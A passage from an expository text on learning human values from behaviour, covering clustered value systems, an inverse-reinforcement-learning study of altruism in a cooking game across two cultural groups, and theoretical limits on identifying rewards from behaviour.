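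### One value system or several?

Combining everyone's weights into a single value system can misrepresent individuals. Suppose four travellers give comfort a weight of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.1, with the rest of each person's weight on low cost. Minimising the total distance from everyone's weight gives a consensus of 0.9, so the fifth traveller's weight has no effect. Minimising the largest distance gives 0.5, which matches nobody's weight. One person can also easily manipulate this second method. If the fifth traveller really agreed with the others but claimed a weight of 0.1, she could move the consensus from 0.9 to 0.5.

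Liscio and colleagues recognised both problems and recommended looking for several consensuses when people fall into natural groups. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) takes this approach, starting from individual value systems that other researchers have estimated.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, start from people's choices instead. They describe a society by one shared value grounding, a small number of value systems, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems. Their algorithm assigns each person to the value system that best matches their choices, adjusts each system to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes to avoid settling too early on a poor grouping.

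The researchers applied the method to 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each answered nine questions about which of two routes they would prefer. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

With one value system for everyone, the method matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. With two it matched 81.5%, and with three 84.5%. The researchers' own score for balancing accuracy against a small number of distinct groups favoured two, but they chose three because the gain in accuracy was clearer:

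| Main value (and its weight) | Travellers | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort (0.92) | About 262 | 86.5% |
| Time efficiency (0.70) | About 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost efficiency (0.89) | About 38 | 81.6% |

Using three value systems instead of one matches about one extra choice for every three travellers. The algorithm used the same nine answers to group people and to measure the fit, so some gain was likely even if the groups did not reflect real differences in values.

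The travellers' circumstances are better evidence for the groups, because the algorithm didn't use them. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% overall, but that was only about six people.

These patterns don't necessarily reflect different values. Each person answered about one kind of trip, so the same person might belong to the time group on Monday and the cost group on Saturday. The cost group also had lower household incomes on average. A traveller who picks the cheaper train may care about comfort as much as anyone else but be unable to afford it.

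### What the names cost in accuracy

The researchers created the comparisons themselves instead of asking the Swiss travellers what they meant by comfort or efficiency. They treated a shorter trip as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. The method reproduced these definitions perfectly, but that doesn't show that travellers share them.

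In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the researchers let the algorithm decide which was more comfortable. The single value system learned for all 388 people gave comfort a weight of 0.99 and almost nothing to time or price. Taken literally, this means that Swiss travellers hardly care about ticket prices. The researchers suspect that the result came from the freedom the algorithm had in the undefined cases. If so, "comfort" may stand for whatever else explained people's choices.

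Their additional experiments show how much accuracy the method gives up to keep the names meaningful:

| What the machine learned | Choices matched | Agreement with the researchers' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions first, then one set of weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| Definitions and one set of weights together | 80.7% | 100% |
| Definitions and three sets of weights together | 84.5% | 100% |
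| One set of weights, with less priority for the definitions | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
| One reward function, without named values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

The first two rows differ because many sets of scores agree with the same comparisons, and not all of them allow a weighted sum to explain people's choices. The comparisons recorded only which route was better on each value, not by how much, so they don't fix the units of each value. Learning the scores and weights together lets the algorithm pick scores that suit the weights, which fits the choices better but makes the weights depend even more on scores that nobody has checked.

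Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the last row that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values can explain, and they present their method as a compromise between accuracy and explanation. Using named values may reduce accuracy less than the table indicates, because the researchers measured the fit on the same choices they used for training. Each traveller judged different trips, so a flexible network could have memorised some of those choices.

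One possible improvement is to let the weights change with the situation. A driver might generally prefer efficiency but put sustainability first in crowded neighbourhoods. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) propose, but do not test, a model in which each person has different weights in different contexts, such as business and leisure trips. They recommend limiting the number of contexts, because otherwise the model might give someone one value system at 9:00 and another at 9:01. With enough contexts, the model could explain any choice as a change in values.

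### Societies whose members act over time

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the train study's approach from single choices to series of actions, again in simulation. One of its two societies had 15 firefighters with five value systems. The other had 28 drivers with 14 value systems, who weighed reaching their destination against pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride.

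The new method also learns a policy for each group. As the policies improve, it shows the simulated people examples of the behaviour these produce and asks which they prefer, both overall and on each value. This addresses a kind of distribution shift, because a fixed set of comparisons may not cover what the policies end up doing. The researchers tested three methods on comparisons they had kept out of the initial training data:

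| Method | Firefighters' preferences matched | Drivers' preferences matched |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 method, with a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| An existing method that asks questions during training | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

Policies trained on the 2025 method's rewards performed badly in both worlds, even though those rewards matched over 90% of the firefighters' preferences. A reward can rank most pairs of recorded examples correctly and still lead an agent trained on it to act badly.

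The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true number of value systems. It found only four to six groups of drivers, although they had 14 value systems. The method merges some groups intentionally to keep its description of the society short. But it also learned the meaning of some values less well, matching the drivers' judgements of comfort only 75% of the time. In some runs, two groups with different value systems had the same policy, so their behaviour would not have revealed that their value systems differed.

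By early 2026, the Madrid researchers had tested their methods on single choices made by real people and on series of actions taken by simulated agents, but not on real people's behaviour over time.

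## What happened when an AI learned altruism from two cultural groups?

Oliveira and colleagues studied real people's behaviour over time, but only in one-minute stretches. They recorded people from two cultural groups in the United States playing a cooking game, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group, and compared how strongly the resulting agents favoured sharing. They also tested the agents on a game about money, which appears in the 2025 article but not in the 2023 preprint.

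### The kitchen

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players cook against the clock. Two chefs each have half a kitchen and can't leave it. A chef earns 10 points by cooking three onions in a pot, filling a bowl with the soup and delivering it. The screen always shows each chef's separate score and the time remaining.

The chef on the left has a short walk to the onions, and the chef on the right has a long one. The left-hand chef can pass an onion across the "cooperation bridge", a square of counter between the two halves. Passing an onion takes time that the left-hand chef could have spent making soup.

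Each participant played three 60-second rounds with a computer-controlled chef, without knowing that it was a bot:

| Round | Participant's side | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, near the onions | Called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed |
| 2 | Right, far from the onions | Passed onions to a random half of the participants and never shared with the rest |
| 3 | Left, near the onions | Called for help, as in Round 1 |

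The researchers recruited 300 adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier studies had described Latinos in the US as more inclined to put a group's welfare ahead of personal gain. Joseph (2025) reports in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that two members of the team had also found young children from Latino families to be unusually generous.

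### What people did

In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one experiment in 1,000. But people varied widely within each group, with standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) larger than the averages, so many probably shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

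The groups differed in sharing by about 0.4 standard deviations. The test result implies that cultural group accounts for only about 4% of the variance in sharing, so a machine given only someone's group could predict very little about how much that person would share.

Receiving help had a clearer effect. Sharing roughly doubled between Round 1 and Round 3 among participants whom the bot helped in Round 2, and barely changed among the others. The researchers tested these two sets of participants separately instead of comparing their changes directly, but the results differ enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

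The difference in sharing between the cultural groups was statistically significant only in Round 1. Round 2 has no sharing to compare, because participants were the ones who needed onions. The lack of a significant difference in Round 3 doesn't prove that the gap had closed, because half the participants had just had an experience that changed how much they shared.

### From onions to rewards

The researchers trained their agents only on Round 1, before the bot had helped anyone. They cut the recordings into short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion reached the participant's own pot or the bridge. They removed the moments when the participant stood still, so the agents could not learn from hesitation. This left 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16%) ended at the bridge.

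These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages above. The other 2,482 onions went into participants' own pots, enough for at most 827 soups, so people shared at least 0.58 onions per soup overall, while the group averages suggest about 0.18. Part of the difference may come from averaging each person's ratio instead of dividing the totals, especially if the averages leave out people who shared onions but delivered no soup. The comparison between the groups may still hold, but the absolute amount people shared is unclear.

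Oliveira and colleagues made four datasets from the traces. One held the Latino participants' traces and another the White participants'. For comparison, a third held all the traces that ended at the bridge, to train a fully altruistic agent, and a fourth held all those that ended in a pot, to train a non-altruistic one.

The reward function is a small neural network that turns 18 numbers into a single reward:

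- six give the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove;
- four give the direction it faces;
- four mark its place on the path from its starting position to the stove with an onion in hand;
- four are yes-or-no answers: whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent has an onion, and whether the other chef has one.

Training follows the maximum-entropy loop described earlier. The network replaces the list of weights, and reinforcement learning finds a policy in each round.

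The researchers chose the 18 inputs by hand and adjusted them after seeing the training results. None of the inputs records whether the other chef has just called for help, what the scores are or how much time is left. The reward function therefore can't distinguish a person who answers requests from one who gives without being asked, or a person who shares only when comfortably ahead from one who shares whatever the score. An input for an onion on the bridge also nearly describes the act of sharing itself. An agent that values onions on the bridge will put them there whether or not the neighbour can use them.

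### Comparing the agents

To compare the four agents, the researchers defined a sharing ratio. They took paths that ended in sharing and paths that ended in cooking, rescaled the learned rewards to a common range, and averaged them over the steps of each path:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

For example, if the steps of a sharing path earn 0.6 on average and those of a cooking path earn 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the non-altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent had a ratio above zero, because both kinds of path include rewarded steps such as carrying an onion.

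The learned reward functions differed between the groups as one would expect. Both gave a high reward for onions in the pot, but the Latino group's function gave more reward for an onion on the bridge or in the other chef's hands.

The sharing ratio is an indirect measure because it compares rewards instead of counting onions. Averaging over steps also hides some of the time lost to sharing. A ten-step path and a four-step path have the same average if each step earns the same reward, but the longer path leaves less time to make soup. According to a University of Washington press release, the Latino-trained agent gave away more onions when it played. That is a more direct comparison, but the article's results for the kitchen rely on the ratio.

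The researchers then applied the same reward functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training. They moved the player, the onion store and the counters to change how much effort sharing took. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher ratio in all six.

This is useful evidence that the difference did not depend on the exact floor plan. It is weaker evidence than six separate successes would be, because the same two reward functions, one trained on each dataset, produced every result. If the Latino reward function by chance gave a higher reward for passing an onion, it would probably do so in every kitchen. Training many more reward functions on randomly mixed groups of participants would show how large a difference can arise by chance. Anyone could try this, since the code and data are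 public. Nobody has recorded people in the new layouts, so there is no human behaviour to compare the agents with.

### The donation test

The researchers call transfer to new kitchens "first-order" generalisation. To test "second-order" generalisation, they wanted a task with little surface resemblance to the kitchen, so they designed a game about giving money away.

The agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Each agent also has expenses of 1 unit per step, or 2 units one time in five. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2.

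To give the agent a reward function for this game, the researchers took two inputs from the kitchen and renamed them. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They carried the learned numbers across with the names:

| Agent | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 |
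| White-trained | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 1 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. Each agent then learned a policy for the new game through 100,000 practice runs. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. The agents tended to donate when they had plenty of money and the other player had run out.

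The agents' budgets help to explain this pattern. The first agent earns about 1.25 units a step on average and spends 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare. The other earns about 0.25 and also spends 1.2. A donated unit therefore keeps the other agent from running out of money for roughly one more step, which is worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 to the White-trained one. If the donor runs out for a step, it loses 2 in reward, which is its own reward of 1 plus the penalty. As a rough guide, donating is worthwhile if the chance that giving the unit away will later make the donor run out is below 13.5% for the Latino-trained agent, or below 4% for the White-trained one.

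Once the researchers had carried over 0.27 and 0.08, the order of the two agents was almost certain. Let A be the total reward an agent expects from its own money, including penalties, and let B be the number of steps for which it expects the other agent to have money. The Latino-trained agent (L) maximises A + 0.27B, and the White-trained agent (W) maximises A + 0.08B. If both have learned the best policy for their own rewards, neither can gain by switching to the other's:

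A(L) + 0.27B(L) ≥ A(W) + 0.27B(W)

A(W) + 0.08B(W) ≥ A(L) + 0.08B(L)

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves 0.19B(L) ≥ 0.19B(W). The Latino-trained agent must make sure the other player has money for at least as many steps, which it can do only by donating. The results held when the researchers doubled the length of the game and changed the chances of high expenses, but the same reasoning applies to those versions.

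The test shows that a number learned in one task can guide planning in another, and that an agent can work out when a donation is affordable. It doesn't show that the agent recognised money and onions as the same kind of thing, because the researchers made that connection. Oliveira and colleagues describe the result as holding "under certain assumptions", warn that features made by hand can introduce bias, and suggest learning such features from many tasks in future research. The press release describes the donation game less carefully, as a check on whether the agents had learned "a general set of values for altruism".

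The choice of which inputs to rename also matters, because a different choice could have produced different weights and perhaps a different amount of giving. Onions in the pot are already becoming soup, so they are more like money spent than money saved. The kitchen had a separate input for whether the agent was holding an onion, which looks like a more natural match for "I have the resource".

### Would people donate as the agents did?

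No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents behave like the groups they learned from. The researchers propose testing this, and accept that if people's choices don't match the predictions, the AI is "culturally misaligned". They cite an earlier experiment in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the way a game is described can change how generous people are, a measure of altruism learned from a game with onions may not apply to one with money.

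Participants received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and suggest paying people for each soup. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, report that small kindnesses are more normative than those that require a larger sacrifice. In the studies they describe, people choose one item from a set such as two green apples and a red one. When they believe someone else will choose next, around 70% or more take a green apple, which leaves the next person a choice. Passing an onion in a game where sharing doesn't affect pay may be closer to this kind of politeness than to giving away savings.

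### Would a clone have done as well?

The researchers accept that supervised learning could also have produced an agent that matched each group's average behaviour. They argue for IRL because a reward function can be applied to new situations that share its features. But they did not train an agent with supervised learning for comparison, so neither of their transfer tests shows that IRL did better.

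A clone would have been easy to test in the new kitchens for comparison. It could have used the same 18 inputs, which describe where the agent is relative to the stove and the bridge. In a new layout, it might have reached both or got stuck behind a counter that was not there before.

The difference between the two groups in the donation game is no evidence for IRL over cloning. A clone can only produce moves around a kitchen, so it couldn't play the donation game directly, but the researchers also had to translate the kitchen reward function before they could use it there. They could have translated a clone just as easily, for instance by making it donate at the rate at which its group had shared onions, and the Latino version would again have given more. Planning with a reward does have a real advantage, since a clone translated this way wouldn't have stopped donating when its own money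 ran low.

Oliveira and colleagues also argue that their reward functions are easier to inspect than a clone. Operators could check the value a reward function assigns to the other agent having an onion, both routinely and after something goes wrong, while a clone contains no such number. However, the reward function is a network with a hidden layer, so this value can depend on the other 17 inputs, and a single number can only summarise it.

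### Culture, gender and politics

The two groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. This matters because men shared more than women in Round 1. According to the article's supplement, that difference was about 10% after controlling for age and politics, double the difference between the cultural groups.

If "about 10%" means 0.10 onions per soup, the different mix of men and women would by itself produce a gap of 0.26 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03 between the groups, out of the observed 0.10. If it means twice the observed gap, the mix would produce a gap of about 0.05. Gender could therefore account for between a quarter and half of the raw difference. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since the researchers controlled for gender and report that Latino participants still shared significantly more.

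The agents had no such correction. They learned from all the traces in each group, so the "Latino" reward function also reflects a group with more men. The same method could have produced a "male" and a "female" agent, perhaps with a larger difference between them. It is also unclear whether the gender difference has anything to do with altruism. Players who are used to video games may find it easier to spare a few seconds, and the experiment can't separate the effect of gaming experience from generosity.

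Politics had a less certain effect. Among participants whom the bot had helped, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than those in the centre. Among the rest, politics made no apparent difference. The researchers calculated that they would need 205 people in each political group to detect a real effect reliably, but they had 141 on the left, 101 in the centre and 58 on the right. The cultural groups also differed politically, with 41% of White participants placing themselves in the centre, compared with 21% of Latino participants.

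Each agent therefore learned the average behaviour of a particular sample. Rajesh Rao, the article's senior author, said in the University of Washington release that the approach should scale with larger and more varied data from each culture, and that a company could use it to tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. More data would make each average more precise, but it would not separate culture from whatever else distinguishes the people in the sample. It would also not remove the variation within each group, which was far larger than the difference between the two groups. Andrew Meltzoff, another researcher on the project, described the work more modestly to Joseph as an initial "proof of concept".

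### Why did receiving help double the sharing?

One round of help from a generous bot, which took about a minute, roughly doubled people's sharing. This effect was about as large as the cultural difference the experiment set out to teach the agents, since Latino participants shared on average about 1.7 times as much as White participants in Round 1. The agents may therefore not have learned a stable value, which one would expect to last for more than a few minutes.

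One explanation is that people learned how much an onion helps. In the earlier formula, where sharing is worth wb − c, their concern for the neighbour (w) could have stayed the same while their estimate of the benefit (b) rose. If so, they must have learned this by seeing what difference a passed onion made. The long walk alone can't explain it, because everyone played on the disadvantaged side in Round 2, and those who got no help did not go on to share more.

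Reciprocity is another possible explanation, as people who had received onions may have wanted to return the favour. Trafton (2026), in *Would you return a favor?*, describes experiments at MIT in which people generally returned generosity only to others of equal or unknown status. Online strangers who take turns on the better side of a kitchen fit that description well. Van Lange and Bergmann also list reciprocity as one reason cooperation is easier in pairs than in groups.

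The bot may instead have taught people a norm. If the chef near the onions passes them across, someone watching may conclude that a player in that position should do so. Oliveira and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the result to "behavioral accommodation", in which people adjust their behaviour to that of others. They didn't ask participants what they believed or intended, which they list as one of the study's limits.

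A further experiment could separate these explanations. If participants watched the bot help a third player, they would see the norm and the benefit without receiving a favour themselves. If Round 3 then paired some of them with an obviously new partner, researchers could test whether the extra sharing was meant for one person or for anyone.

The reward functions could not represent any of this, because their inputs describe the kitchen at a single moment and leave out what happened in the previous round. If the researchers had trained on Round 3, they would probably have obtained one reward function for people the bot had helped and a more selfish one for people it hadn't, even though people had been assigned to the two halves at random.

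No one appears to have replicated the kitchen experiment yet, but related research suggests that this problem is common. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. In each round, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund, which grows and is then divided equally. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player earns more by holding back. Using a form of IRL that lets a person switch between a cooperative and an uncooperative intention, they found that 21.4% of players kept switching. They also cite a meta-analysis in which 61.3% of people were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others do. A single fixed weight on other people's welfare would not describe either kind of player well.

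Observing people with different partners could help. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model two chefs with a reward of the form

what a chef acts on = the chef's own reward + λ × the other chef's reward,

where λ is the chef's level of altruism. A selfish chef has a λ of 0, and a spiteful one has a negative λ. They prove that watching a single pairing generally leaves the chefs' own rewards ambiguous, even for an observer who knows every λ. Watching each chef in several sufficiently different groups can remove nearly all of the ambiguity.

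They tried this in their own version of *Overcooked* with simulated antisocial chefs. They inferred what each chef wanted, then designed new agents with a higher λ. When the estimates mixed up a chef's own wants with its attitude to others, agents meant to be altruistic could work against their partners. In the Washington study, every participant faced the same kind of bot in Round 1. Varying the partner would have given the researchers better evidence. But the method also assumes that λ stays the same whoever the partner is, which isn't true of a person who shares only with those who have shared first.

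## Can behaviour alone settle what someone values?

More recordings improve an estimate of someone's values only if they could help distinguish between the possible explanations of the person's behaviour. Values are identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would leave only one explanation. Lazzati and Metelli note that, under every common model of how people act, even exact knowledge of a person's policy is not enough to identify their reward function.

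### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that any constant reward, like the zero reward that Ng and Russell had to avoid, makes all behaviour optimal. The noisily rational choice rule excludes a constant reward as the explanation for non-random behaviour. Under that rule, someone with nothing to gain would choose at random, so a cook who passes onions three times out of four must want something.

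The rule still allows some strange explanations. Suppose a reward function gives the cook 5 points whenever she picks up an onion and takes away 5 whenever she lets go of one. Ignoring discounting, the points cancel out as long as she ends the evening empty-handed, so she behaves exactly as she would without them. Someone inspecting this reward function might conclude that she loves picking up onions and hates letting go of them. Researchers call this kind of change to a reward function potential shaping.

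Cao and colleagues show how much freedom it leaves. In a kitchen with 100 situations and 4 possible actions in each, a reward function contains 400 numbers. The cook's policy supplies only 300 independent facts about them, because the chances of the 4 actions always add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each situation. For a noisily rational person, every reward function that fits has the form

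reward for an action = λ log(chance of the action) + worth of the current situation − γ × average worth of the next situation,

where λ sets how random her choices are and γ is the discount factor. Her policy fixes the first term. Any numbers will do for the worth of the situations, provided the formula uses the same ones throughout.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a cook's behaviour is more ambiguous if her reward depends on what happens after she acts. Suppose one in ten passed onions falls on the floor. A cook who gets 1 from a safe arrival and nothing from a fall can expect 0.9 from each pass, and so can a cook who gets nothing from a safe arrival and 9 from a fall. They pass equally often, so how often a cook passes doesn't show whether she wants the onion to arrive or to fall.

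But in a kitchen where half the onions fall, the helpful cook expects a reward of 0.5 from passing and the other cook expects 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be wrong about those actions in almost any way. The proof covers rewards that depend on an action's outcome, but not those that depend only on the situation and the action.

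### Watching someone in a second kitchen

Recording both cooks in a kitchen where half the onions fall would soon show which of them likes the mess. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, watching someone in two environments is enough to determine their reward function up to a constant.

In a single environment, behaviour reflects the sum of what an action is worth in itself and what it leads to. Suppose a cook's choices imply that leaving an onion on the bridge is worth 3 to her when her neighbour collects half of those she leaves. In another kitchen, he collects them all, and leaving one is worth 4. If the act itself is worth x to her and his getting the onion is worth y, then

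x + 0.5y = 3

x + y = 4

so x and y are both 2. She cares whether he gets the onion, but she would also put it there if he never collected it, perhaps because of a rule. The first kitchen alone would have given only the first equation.

Real problems have more unknowns, because the worth of each later situation can also differ between the two kitchens. Two environments are still enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Sometimes it is also enough to observe two people who want the same things but discount the future differently, such as a patient cook and an impatient one.

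The proof assumes that the person wants the same things in both environments and is noisily rational exactly as modelled. The machine must also know how random her choices are. If the environments are too similar, small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Sometimes no reward function fits both sets of behaviour, which shows that at least one assumption is false. The Washington kitchen game might have been an example, since players whom the bot had helped later shared about twice as much.

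### The cook who hates sharing

All these results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn without that assumption. They treat a person's policy as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The machine has to infer both the reward function and the planner, but can observe only the policy.

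The onion rule shows the problem. With the consistency coefficient α written in, it says:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × worth of passing))

Suppose one cook likes sharing, so passing is worth 1 to her, and her α is 1. She passes 73% of the time. Another cook hates sharing, so passing is worth −1 to her. But she is anti-rational, with an α of −1, so she tends to choose whatever she likes least. Her value for passing multiplied by her α is 1, the same as for the first cook, so she also passes 73% of the time.

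Watching them in other kitchens wouldn't help, because reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point in general by supposing that the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, any reward function could be paired with some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour.

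If the machine has to act on her behalf, it can't even rule out a large loss by being cautious. Whatever it does, she might have a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The same problem arises with ordinary mistakes, which are more plausible in a cook than anti-rationality. Suppose a cook passes onions to her neighbour on quiet evenings but keeps them on busy ones. She may care about him only when helping is easy, or she may always care but panic under pressure and forget him. She might welcome a reminder in the second case but would find it annoying in the first. Recording a thousand more busy evenings would not show which explanation is right, because she would keep the onions either way.

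### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring values from behaviour. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

A planner and a reward function that produce the cook's policy can't be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. If the cook wants nothing and follows a fixed script, her planner is just the policy and her reward function is zero, so this explanation is close to the simplest possible. The explanation with an anti-rational cook is only two minus signs longer than the one with a rational cook.

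Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is probably much longer, because it would have to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, we can't use simplicity to distinguish the rational cook from the anti-rational one.

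They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the cook with a fixed script, but other absurd explanations could divide the complexity more evenly and still meet the requirement.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't show what ought to be. The comparison is loose, because what a cook wants is a fact about her, and whether anyone ought to act on it is a separate question.

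The argument shows that a machine can't infer values from behaviour without assumptions, but some of the assumptions it needs are easy to accept. If we assume that people choose what they want more often than what they hate, we can rule out the anti-rational cook. It is much harder to find an assumption that would show whether the other cook panics on busy evenings.

### Models that allow for bias

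One response is to build known human failings into the model of the person, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Armstrong and Mindermann describe the paper's method as using Bayesian inference to identify particular biases and the person's preferences at the same time.

One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting. Most IRL methods assume that each further day of delay reduces a reward's worth by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive research suggesting that people are better described by a hyperbolic curve, such as

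present worth = reward / (1 + k × delay).

Suppose k is 2, with delays measured in days, and passing an onion takes 4 points of effort from the cook now but brings her 10 points of satisfaction tomorrow. When it is time to pass the onion, the satisfaction is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3 to her, less than the effort, so she keeps it. The day before, the effort was one day away and counted for 4/3 ≈ 1.3, while the satisfaction was two days away and counted for 10/5 = 2. So she planned to share, and may have left a bowl of onions by the bridge to make it easier.

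A model with ordinary discounting can't explain both choices with these two rewards, because its ranking of the options wouldn't change as the moment approached. We would have to treat one choice as a mistake or add another want. The hyperbolic model explains both choices, and implies that the cook who keeps her onions does value sharing. Allowing for false beliefs helps in the same way, as with the cook who thought her neighbour had plenty.

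This makes better use of the evidence, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers choose which biases the model may consider. The cook might instead enjoy preparing to share and dislike sharing. A machine makes a normative assumption if it treats her plan as her real preference and her later choice as the lapse.

Another possibility is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

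### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent. Small errors in the model would be tolerable if they caused only small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is not guaranteed for the standard models.

They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible policies in the same order. If the machine is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large.

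Suppose a reward function subtracts 990 points when the cook picks up an onion and adds 1,000 one step later, when she puts it down. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 990 to her, so the two amounts cancel and do not affect her behaviour. With a factor of 0.98, it is worth only 980, so she would lose 10 points on every onion, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. A machine that used the wrong factor could therefore infer a reward function that ranks her options very differently from the way she does.

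An error in the consistency coefficient is harmless by this measure, because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same amount. (The coefficient mattered in the earlier onion predictions because the machine took the cost of passing as given and inferred only the benefit.)

These are worst cases, and few people have huge hidden rewards that happen to cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which reward functions a machine considers might avoid some of the problem, though the limits must not exclude the true reward function. A reward based on a few features, such as soups and passed onions, would leave less room for such cancellations.

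Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that small biases in the model of the person, chosen to do the most harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, more accurate models of people would reliably give better estimates of their values.

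Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, a single best-fitting reward function, fails in most real cases. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for sharing differ by only 0.002 but lead to opposite behaviour.

Some experimental evidence supports improving the models. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate ones reduced those errors. Skalse and Abate also report that a machine can be badly wrong about what a person values if it is mistaken about which options the person had. If the bridge was already full, for example, a cook who kept her onion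 may have had no choice.

### Following a rule without wanting to

Even a perfect model of planning would not show whether someone passes onions because she wants to or because she thinks she should. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Zhi-Xuan Tan and Desmond Ong studied how people tell norms from desires. They recruited 200 Americans online and showed them two illustrated stories:

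- Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table instead of taking it to the return station. Casey has been watching, and can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing.
- Avery throws a piece of crumpled paper on a city street. Darcy sees this, and can ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing.

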